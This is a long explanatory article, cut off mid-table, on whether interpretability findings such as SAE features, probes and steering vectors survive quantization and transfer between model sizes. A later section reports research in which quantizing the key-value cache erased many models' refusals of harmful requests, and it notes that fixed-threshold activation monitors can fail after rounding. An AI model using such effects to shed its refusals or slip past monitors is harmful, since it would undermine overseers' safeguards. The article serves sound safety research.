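# Do interpretability findings survive quantization and transfer across model sizes?

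## What it means for a finding to carry over, and how quantization works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network does through the computations inside it. Quantization shrinks a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits each, so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. A finding made in one version of a language model has to carry over if someone relies on it in another version, which may be larger, quantized, or both.

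Small models take less compute to run and analyze, so much interpretability work starts with them. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe that many studies used toy or small models, and that their insights apply to the largest models only if similar structures form in both, a property called universality. Without it, researchers would have to interpret each model separately. Quantization creates a second gap between the models researchers study and the ones people use. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), a growing body of safety audits and steering methods relies on full-precision (16-bit) models, while the deployed copies may be quantized.

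Researchers also sometimes study a quantized model first and then check the finding at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied how two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), do hidden arithmetic while processing meaningless filler such as rows of dots. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek V3 alone would fill about 1,340 gigabytes. Brauer and colleagues had three or four graphics processors with 150 gigabytes each, so they worked on 4-bit copies. They then repeated one analysis on the official DeepSeek V3 checkpoint, which is natively in 8 bits. The task was to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. In examples that the model answered correctly, both numbers appeared among the ten strongest numerical candidates inside the model 63.1% of the time at 4 bits and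 63.6% at 8 bits. They were the two strongest candidates 34.0% of the time at 4 bits and 28.6% at 8 bits, and the point where the second number was clearest moved by four filler positions. The main finding held, but some details shifted, and the re-check covered only one model and one task.

Smaller laboratories reach the same memory limit with smaller models. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which tested whether a model's internal state reveals a coming mistake, used four processors with 10 gigabytes of memory each. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did not fit at 16 bits and were run at 4 bits, which the paper warns can alter the representations under study. The 4-bit models gave the same qualitative results as three smaller 16-bit models, but because model and precision changed together, this agreement cannot isolate the effect of rounding.

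Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns open models, and it often rests on a single preprint. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of interpretability tools on quantized models as still "preliminary".

### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. For layer *l*,

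h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the attention heads and f(l) that of the MLP, also known as the feed-forward layer. An attention head moves information between tokens: it assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then adds up transformed versions of their vectors in those proportions. The MLP works on one token at a time, and a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that it computes. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

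A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, which are set during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Weight-only quantization rounds the weights and leaves the activations in 16 bits, but the activations still change because the model computes them from the rounded weights.

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable property of the text; for the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest properties such as "animal" and "pet". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to pull features apart. It rewrites an activation vector x as

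x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

where b is a constant, the d's are a large dictionary of feature directions, and nearly all the c's are zero for any one token.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. In the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, one attention head records which token came before each position. For example, if a text has already contained the name "Dursley" and the letter "D" comes up again, a second head uses that record to raise the score of "urs".

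A researcher can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it or setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is a more specific test, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run or model into another and checks whether the associated behaviour appears there too.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, usually by taking a weighted sum and comparing it with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to the residual stream to change behaviour, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set.

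### Rounding, worked through

Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. A simple scheme uses fifteen of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, as codes. The quantizer finds the largest weight in absolute value, divides it by 7 to get a scale, divides every weight by that scale, and rounds to the nearest code. To use the weights again, the software multiplies each code by the scale. With a largest weight of 0.70, the scale is 0.1:

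| Original weight | Divided by scale | Code | Restored weight | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0% |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.05 here, for every weight. Small weights therefore change most in proportion to their size, and the smallest rounds to zero.

Rounding affects the model by changing each layer's output. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and rounding adds an error matrix E, the output becomes Wx + Ex. The extra term enters the residual stream, which feeds into all later layers. Rounding a small weight can therefore change the output substantially when that weight multiplies a large activation. Suppose the four weights above multiply activations of 1, 2, 10 and 5. The original weights give 0.93 and the rounded ones give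 1.3, and nearly all of the difference comes from the third weight, whose error was only 0.04.

One large weight can also reduce the accuracy of the other weights that share its scale. Had the first weight been 7.0, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three would all have become zero. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis et al., 2022) identifies this as the main difficulty with using one scale for a whole matrix. Using more scales limits the damage. Per-channel quantization gives each row of the matrix (all the weights that feed one output) its own scale. Group quantization divides the weights further, into blocks of, say, 32, 64 or 128, so that an extreme value affects only its own block. The extra scales take up little space, since one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

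### How the main quantizers differ

Round-to-nearest (RTN) is the procedure in the table, with whatever scales the user chooses. It needs no sample text and does not offset one weight's error against another's.

NF4 replaces the evenly spaced levels with sixteen that are closer together near zero, where most trained weights lie. By default, the widely used software library bitsandbytes gives each block of 64 weights its own scale, according to the settings in *Compress and Forget* (2026).

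HQQ both scales and shifts the grid. In the notation of *Beyond Outliers* (2026), it encodes a weight w as round(w/s + z), where s is the scale and z, the zero-point, moves the levels up or down. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) explains that HQQ holds the scale fixed and uses only the weights to search for the z that minimises a penalty tolerant of a few large errors.

LLM.int8(), a method from Dettmers and colleagues, multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations, with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights. If any activation in a dimension exceeds 6.0 in magnitude, the method keeps that dimension in 16 bits, because a few very large values would otherwise make the rest much less precise.

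GPTQ runs calibration text through the model and tries to preserve each layer's output on that text. It rounds the weights one column at a time and, according to *Calibration of Large Model Quantization based on HiFloat4 Format* (2026), adjusts the columns in the same block that it hasn't rounded yet to cancel the rounding error so far.

According to the summary in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), AWQ uses calibration text to find the channels of weights that matter most, then protects them by multiplying them by a scale factor before rounding.

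Suppose GPTQ quantizes the same four weights, with the activations 1, 2, 10 and 5 as its only calibration data. Rounding the third weight up makes the output too high, so GPTQ compensates by lowering the fourth weight from 0.01 to about −0.07, then rounds it to −0.1. The output is now 0.8, much closer to the true 0.93 than the 1.3 from plain rounding. However, the fourth weight has changed sign and is further from its original value than plain rounding would leave it. The correction works for inputs that resemble the calibration text. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) points out the risk of overfitting to that text, and GPTQ may do little to preserve a feature that the text never activated.

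"4-bit" is thus a loose description, and it also doesn't specify which parts of the model were quantized. The Kimi K2 copy that Brauer and colleagues used has 4-bit weights only in its routed experts, the blocks of MLP weights that the model chooses among for each token. All its attention projections stay in 16 bits. Their DeepSeek V3 copy uses AWQ and exempts only one attention projection. A stable attention pattern would therefore be weaker evidence that a finding survives quantization in Kimi K2 than in DeepSeek V3.

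### Five things that can survive separately

A claim that a finding "survives quantization" can mean at least five different things, and each calls for its own measurement.

| What may survive | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Output behaviour | Perplexity, accuracy on a benchmark, the share of individual answers that change |
| Geometry of activations | Cosine similarity or distance between activation vectors; the error of an SAE's reconstruction |
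| Single features | Whether the same SAE feature, or an unchanged probe, responds to the same text in both versions |
| Causal role of components | Ablation or activation patching, repeated in each version |
| Effect of an intervention | The change in behaviour from the same steering vector at the same strength, and the cost to other abilities |

Output behaviour is the easiest to check and is what developers usually report. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text on average, so lower is better. Averages can hide changes in individual answers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy was similar before and after compression, even though some answers had flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Behaviour can also change when the model's internals have barely changed, because a tiny error can decide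 between two candidate tokens that are almost tied.

Quantization can remove features without making the model's output noticeably worse. In one test in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounding to 6 bits slightly improved perplexity, but only 51.3% of the active features survived. The paper reports that features are most likely to be lost if they respond only weakly even at their peak.

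Geometric measures can also miss the loss of a feature. If a feature accounts for 0.5% of an activation vector's squared length and is at right angles to everything else, deleting it still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.9975 between the old and new vectors, where 1 means that they point the same way. Reconstruction error, which researchers often report as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), has a similar weakness because it also adds everything together. A high cosine similarity also needs a baseline, since two activation vectors from unrelated texts may already be quite similar if both have the same few large coordinates. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring a noise floor for such comparisons.

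Researchers can test whether a probe finding survives quantization in two ways. They can train a probe on the 16-bit model and apply the same probe to the quantized copy, which tests whether the property can still be read correctly from the old direction. Or they can train a new probe on the quantized copy, which tests only whether the property can be read somewhere. The second test is easier to pass, and passing it doesn't show that a monitor using the original probe still works.

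Gupta and colleagues show that a model's output can mostly hold even when the components that produce it fail. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its logit. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, Gupta and colleagues rounded only the weights of ten such heads to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution to the gap between the two names' logits fell by 1.70, but the gap itself fell by only 0.54, because changes elsewhere in the network made up the other 1.16. They deliberately calibrated the rounding badly, so the figures don't show what a good quantizer does, but they do show that a mostly unchanged output is poor evidence that the original heads still work as they did before.

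An intervention must be tested separately, because a direction can look the same in both versions of a model and still change behaviour by a different amount. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports such tests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the 8-bit and NF4 modes of bitsandbytes. It describes both modes as weight-only, but the 8-bit mode also rounds activations if it follows LLM.int8(). The paper does not cover GPTQ or AWQ, which may behave differently.

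The same five questions apply between models of different sizes, but the models' parts no longer correspond one to one. A quantized copy has the same layers, heads and coordinates as its original, so a researcher can compare head 7 in layer 12 of one with the same head in the other. A larger model in the same family may have more layers and a longer residual-stream vector, and its coordinates have no fixed relation to those of the smaller one. A steering vector with 2,048 numbers cannot be added to a residual stream with 4,096. The researcher first has to match heads by what they do, or fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that translates one model's activations into the other's. If the transfer then fails, the map may be at fault rather than the finding.

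### Models with no public 16-bit original

The usual experiment compares a quantized model with its original, but for some important open models, nobody outside the developer can do this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, whose expert weights, more than 90% of the total, are in a 4-bit format named MXFP4. *QATFactory* (2026) explains that each block of 32 weights in this format shares an 8-bit scale, which is why OpenAI lists 4.25 bits per weight and not 4. The published sizes are consistent with this figure. The larger model has 114.71 billion MLP weights, which take about 57 GiB at 4.25 bits, and 2.1 billion other weights, which take about 4 GiB at 16 bits. The sum is close to the listed checkpoint size of 60.8 GiB.

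OpenAI ran the later stages of training with the quantized weights in place, rather than simply rounding a finished model, so that the model could adapt to them. Other developers have also used this method, called quantization-aware training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied it to the expert weights of a reasoning model, and the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports all benchmark results at 4 bits. Users can unpack the 4-bit weights to make a higher-precision copy, but this does not restore the lost detail. In the example above, the copy would store 0.1 as a 16-bit number, and the original 0.06 would still be gone. Comparing the copy with the 4-bit release would therefore reveal almost nothing about the effects of rounding.

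The newest and largest case is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. Its developers trained it at that precision from the first stage after pretraining. When a user asked on the model's Hugging Face page whether a 16-bit version would follow, others, apparently also users, replied that the 4-bit version is the model. No 16-bit release seems to exist, though Moonshot AI has not ruled one out on that page.

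A company may keep more precise weights internally. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process that keeps 32-bit master copies of the expert weights for the optimizer, the program that updates them, but rounds them to 4 bits before each computation. A researcher with access to those master copies would still have numbers that the model did not compute with during that stage of training.

For models like these, a finding made directly on the released version already applies to what people run. But evidence from models rounded after training may not apply to them, because the weights in those experiments, unlike the weights of these models, had no chance to adjust to the rounding.

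## Outlier activations: why a few huge values matter

At 8 bits, round-to-nearest can store each value as a whole number from −127 to 127. Suppose it rounds the activations 0.7, −0.21 and 0.06 together. The largest sets the step between levels at 0.7/127, or about 0.0055, so rounding barely changes any of the three. If the group also includes an activation of 60, the step grows to 60/127, or about 0.47.

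| Activation | Restored without the 60 | Restored with the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.47 |
| −0.21 | −0.209 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 60 | (absent) | 60 |

Any feature that depended on the two smallest values is lost, even though the restored group of four has a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with the original.

### Is there a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters?

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues found that large language models regularly produce outlier activations. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. Their ten models, with up to 13 billion parameters, came from three separate training codebases, which made a software bug an unlikely explanation. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from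 35% to 75%. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in only 6 dimensions.

When Dettmers and colleagues set those few dimensions to zero, the average attention weight on the top token fell from about 40% to about 20%, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

The outliers also explain why simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations failed in larger models. With one scale per matrix, perplexity rose from 13.30 to 14.59 at 6.7 billion parameters and from 12.45 to 19.08 at 13 billion, so the larger model became worse than the smaller one. With a separate scale for each token's activation vector, the 13-billion-parameter model still had a perplexity of 16.49. The separate scales helped only partly because the outlier dimensions are large for most tokens,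 so most vectors contain an extreme value that enlarges their scale.

The jump looks sudden partly because the outliers are plotted against parameter count. When the graph uses perplexity instead, they spread smoothly as models improve. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that model size is only one of several factors, which also include the amount and quality of training data.

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested the role of training directly by training models with the same architecture from scratch under different settings, then rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits. At 6 billion parameters, average benchmark performance fell by only 0.09% with a strong penalty on large weights (a weight decay of 0.1), compared with 1.36% with a weak penalty of 0.001. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training update, also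 helped. Models trained in the 16-bit format fp16 were more sensitive to this rounding than models trained in bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

With the best settings, a model of 52 billion parameters lost only about a quarter of a percent in performance across eight tasks when rounded to 8 bits, so a model well past the supposed threshold can tolerate simple 8-bit rounding. Ahmadian and colleagues did not train a second model of that size with poor settings, so this result doesn't show how much each setting matters at that scale. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports a similar result from a change in architecture. At 7 billion parameters, a modified transformer block kept outliers low and matched the training performance of the standard design.

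Newer models differ even more. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded each model's largest activation. The five models below each have 27 to 35 billion parameters in total. "A3B" marks mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Largest activation |
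|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 |

Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but differences between families were much greater. Gemma 3 4B reached at least 245,760, about seven times the peak of Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Longer training also went with higher peaks. In one model, Ling-mini, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Chen and colleagues observed finished models and do not claim to know what causes the differences. They also measured single peaks, whereas Dettmers and colleagues counted persistent dimensions. Still, parameter count is a poor guide to how extreme a model's activations will be, and the 6.7 billion figure is best read as a description of the models available in 2022.

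### Two kinds of outlier

A massive activation is a single huge value at one coordinate of one token, whereas an outlier dimension is large for many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper reports at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short text. These were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

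These values hardly depend on the text, but the model needs them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four to zero in the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity became too large to compute, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each value with its average over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. More generally, zeroing a component in an ablation study can make it look like part of a task's circuit when it only supplies a constant. Massive activations can also dominate an SAE's reconstruction score.

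Using the 2022 definition of outlier dimensions, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions held massive activations, but the two kinds of outlier can overlap in other models. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B has a massive activation at the first token and is also unusually large for most other tokens.

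Outlier dimensions seem to control the scale of the other dimensions, an effect Qiu and colleagues trace to normalization. Before each attention or MLP block, most current models divide a token's vector by its overall size, so one large value shrinks all the others. The model then multiplies each value by a learned weight. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, most of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004. The outlier dimension therefore rescaled the others but contributed little to the block's input itself. A large value in the residual stream is not evidence that its dimension represents an important property of the text.

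### From a massive activation to an attention sink

For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The value is the transformed vector that the head passes on. The head scores each available token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives much of this weight but contributes little content.

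Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations help to create sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. Attention then applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which steers its vector toward one particular direction. Full stops and line breaks can reach the same direction, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.
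2. An early MLP amplifies that direction. In a few coordinates its output grows with the square of the vector's alignment, so a well-aligned token gets values in the thousands and most tokens get almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer.
3. The residual stream carries the huge values forward. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less in those coordinates, until a block near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign.
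4. Normalization makes these tokens look alike. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which two are 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest are 0.2. After normalization the two become about 55 and −32, and the rest become 0.004. Without the two huge values, the rest would have become 1. Nearly everything specific to the token has disappeared.
5. The head computes the token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, and the token receives a large weight whatever the text is about.

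The first step is reliable. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of a text.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) proposes an explanation for why training produces this arrangement. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no update would be useful. It can still leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Pushing all the other weights toward zero takes very large differences between scores, and because softmax never outputs an exact zero, training keeps increasing those differences. In BERT, an older language model, more than 97% of the outliers coincided with separators, full stops and commas. On this account, strong attention to the first token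 often means that a head is inactive, and attention sinks probably make up much of any agreement between attention patterns before and after quantization.

### Can the two be separated?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

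| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

An extra normalization step removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, also removed most of the massive activations, and it made sinks more common. Training only on predictions with a long context made sinks rare, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce attention sinks, but a model trained without them can develop sinks another way. Deleting them from a trained model that already relies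 on them is still unsafe, as the collapse of LLaMA2-7B shows.

It is less certain that the outliers can be removed without hurting performance. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with models of 2 billion parameters, DynamicTanh failed to train at the normal learning rate. At a much lower rate, it ended with a loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a low learning rate throughout, which may explain why they saw no drop in performance.

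Massive activations and outlier dimensions also respond differently to gating. A gate is a small learned function that can turn down a head's output directly, so the head can stay inactive without a sink. Qwen3-Next, which has such gates, shows no prominent massive activations in Qiu and colleagues' measurements, and its largest residual-stream value is only 38.5. Yet it still has an outlier dimension, 1572, which is larger than all the others across tokens.

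Evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI's gpt-oss models have massive activations. The models give each attention head a learned sink that doesn't belong to any real token, and Qiu and colleagues report that this eliminates massive activations. But Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of about 43,000 in gpt-oss-20b and found that the model meets the usual definition of having them.

### What the remedies do to a finding

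Engineers have several ways to quantize activations despite the outliers, and each has different consequences for reusing a probe, a feature or a steering vector.

LLM.int8() uses **mixed precision**, keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounding the rest to 8. In tests by Dettmers and colleagues, this brought the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity down from 19.08 to its original 12.45. In models up to that size, at most seven dimensions had to stay in 16 bits. The method doesn't change what each coordinate represents, so a researcher can apply an old probe or steering vector without converting it. Most features presumably lie in the ordinary dimensions, which are still rounded but no longer share a scale with the outliers.

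**Smoothing** shifts part of the scale from the activations to the weights. SmoothQuant is the best-known example. If D is a diagonal matrix with one scale factor for each coordinate, then

Wx = (WD)(D⁻¹x)

so the layer's output is the same before rounding. In the opening example, dividing the 60 by 10 and multiplying its weights by 10 would cut the step from 0.47 to 0.047. The three small activations would then come back as 0.71, −0.19 and 0.05. The cost is that the weights for that coordinate are now ten times larger and may coarsen the rounding of other weights.

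A probe that reads the smoothed activations needs the same correction. If smoothing divides a coordinate by 10, the probe's weight for that coordinate must be multiplied by 10 to give the same score. Comparing raw activations before and after smoothing, for instance by cosine similarity, would not separate this deliberate rescaling from actual damage.

**Rotation** spreads an outlier over many coordinates. Chen and colleagues name QuaRot and SpinQuant as methods of this type. A rotation matrix R preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so

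Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

and the output is again unchanged before rounding. A lone value of 60 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates becomes about 0.94 in each.

After such a rotation, a statement like "dimension 1415 holds a massive activation" no longer means anything, because the new dimension 1415 is a mixture of all the old ones. A direction can still be used if it is rotated along with the model. If v is a probe or feature direction, then Rv gives the same reading in the rotated model, since (Rv)·(Rx) = v·x. Steering vectors and the encoder and decoder of an SAE have to be rotated too. Someone who adds the original v instead would be pushing the model in an essentially unrelated direction, and might wrongly blame quantization when steering fails. If the method rotates only the residual stream, the MLP neurons and the attention weights stay the same before rounding, so claims about individual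 neurons and heads keep their meaning. These results follow from the algebra, but experiments are needed to measure how much of a rotated feature survives rounding.

Gating and similar changes to the architecture prevent many outliers from forming. Bondarenko and colleagues trained small versions of OPT, an open language model, with and without a gate on each attention head, then rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. At 125 million parameters, rounding raised perplexity from 15.84 to 21.18 in the standard model but only from 15.55 to 16.02 in the gated one. At 1.3 billion, perplexity rose from 12.13 to about 990 in the standard model, and it still more than doubled in the gated one, from 12.21 to 29.95.

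Qiu and colleagues later added a second gate after each normalization step to suppress outlier dimensions as well. In a model with about 24 billion parameters, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits, with smoothing, lowered the average benchmark score by 1.2 points when both gates were used and by 1.5 points with gated attention alone. That difference is small for a single pair of training runs, but it was larger on a test of multilingual mathematics, where scores fell by 3.7 and 6.7 points respectively.

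For interpretability, a gated model is a new model rather than a compressed copy of an ungated one, because the two models' coordinates have no fixed relation. Its attention patterns also have to be read differently, since a head can give a token a high weight and still pass on almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed. Findings about which heads attend to the first token would have to be established again.

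### What weight-only tests leave out

Weight-only quantization does not round activations, so the loss in the opening example cannot happen. Outliers still matter indirectly because they magnify the error in any weight that multiplies them.

Most interpretability tests on quantized models use weight-only methods, which don't quantize activations. The 8-bit mode in *Steering Under Compression* may be an exception, but if it follows LLM.int8(), it still leaves the largest outliers unquantized. These tests therefore avoid much of the difficulty of quantizing outlier activations, which researchers have worked on since 2022.

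Some deployed models, including Kimi K3, run with 8-bit activations. Ahmadian and colleagues explain that weight-only quantization speeds up a model mainly by reducing the amount of data it has to move. As models grow, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and faster 8-bit arithmetic requires both weights and activations to be 8-bit.

Researchers who quantize activations usually report perplexity or benchmark scores, as Bondarenko and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues do. Few appear to re-examine features or circuits afterward. The closest evidence comes from the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Keys and values are activations, and in long conversations the cache can take up more memory than anything else, so developers often compress it.

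Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only the KV cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and counted how many harmful requests each model refused with a 16-bit cache but answered with a compressed one. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on one benchmark, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1's perplexity climbed to 31, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. The bit width at which models failed also varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B failed at 6 bits, in both perplexity and refusals, while Gemma 2 9B held up at 3 bits and then lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2.

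Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to outliers. They build on earlier findings that refusal depends on a few directions in activation space. If the channels that carry refusal have a small range and share a scale with an outlier channel, rounding erases their values, as it erased −0.21 and 0.06. Giving each channel its own scale should then repair the damage. For channels with a tenth of the outlier's range, their formula predicts that separate scales remove 99% of the squared rounding error.

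For each model, Xu and colleagues tested this in the layer where rounding the cache caused the largest loss of refusals. Separate scales prevented more than 70% of the losses in five of the nine main models, including Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B, and between 30% and 70% in the other four, including Llama and Qwen. A shared scale therefore accounts for much of the damage, but not all of it. This test used a single scale for all tokens in a layer, which makes outliers more harmful than the per-token scales in their main tests do.

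The damage also occurs with a standard deployment setting. With an 8-bit floating-point cache in the serving software vLLM, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one format and 7.1% in a more precise one. It lost only 0.2% under simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels, so testing with the right number of bits but the wrong format would not have revealed the problem.

These are mostly measurements of behaviour, and we can't tell from a lost refusal whether the model failed to represent the request as harmful or represented it as harmful and answered anyway. Telling these apart requires measurements inside the model. *HeadQ* (2026) replaces the cached keys with rounded ones at a single step, keeps the current token at full precision, and records how each head's attention and output change. Repeating that procedure with a probe for harmfulness, or with SAE features, could test whether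 an interpretability finding survives a quantized cache. Until someone does this, we can't assume that a finding that holds under weight-only rounding also holds when the cache or other activations are quantized.

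## Feature by feature: sparse autoencoders on quantized Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan measured how rounding only the weights changes individual features in two open models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is about thirty times larger.

For each model, Duan ran the same Wikipedia text through the 16-bit version and a quantized copy, then used the same published SAE to encode the residual stream at the same layer of both (layer 4 in Pythia, layer 12 in Gemma). Because the text, layer and SAE were fixed, any difference must come from the weights. Using one SAE for both also avoids the problem that two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features.

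RTN quantization, with one scale per output channel, was applied to the attention and MLP matrices but not to the embeddings or normalization weights. A feature fires on a token if its activation is above zero. The analysis covers only "active" features, which fire on more than one token in a thousand in the 16-bit model. These make up 5,688 of the 32,768 features in Pythia's SAE and 7,144 of the 16,384 in Gemma's.

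If xₜ is a feature's activation on token t in the 16-bit model and yₜ is its activation on the same token in the rounded one, the feature's score is the Pearson correlation

c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over all tokens. Duan calls a feature "survived" if c is above 0.9, "degraded" from 0.5 to 0.9, and "damaged" below 0.5.

### What a correlation of 0.9 means

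Suppose that rounding only adds noise n, independent of the feature's signal, so that y = x + n. If σₓ² and σₙ² are the variances of the signal and the noise, then

c = σₓ / √(σₓ² + σₙ²), and so σₙ² / σₓ² = 1/c² − 1

At c = 0.9 the noise has about 23% of the signal's variance, and at c = 0.5 it has three times the signal's variance. The "degraded" band therefore ranges from mildly noisy readings to ones in which noise makes up three-quarters of the variance.

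Actual errors are less even than this because most features are zero on most tokens, and a small disturbance can switch one on or off. If a rare feature always fires at the same strength, and rounding silences it on some tokens without making it fire on others, the correlation is roughly the square root of the share of firings that remain. The correlation falls to 0.9 when the feature misses 19% of its tokens and to 0.5 when it misses 75%. This switching can account for most of the error. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) rounded stored activations from GPT-2 small to 4 bits with one scale per token. In the features that this degraded or damaged, a median of 84% of the squared error came from tokens on which the feature fired in only one of the two versions.

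Correlation also ignores overall scale. If rounding halved all of a feature's activations, c would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed activation level would miss cases it used to catch.

### From 8 bits to 4

The table gives the results for both models. In each row, the active features that neither survived nor were damaged count as degraded.

| Bits | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
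|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
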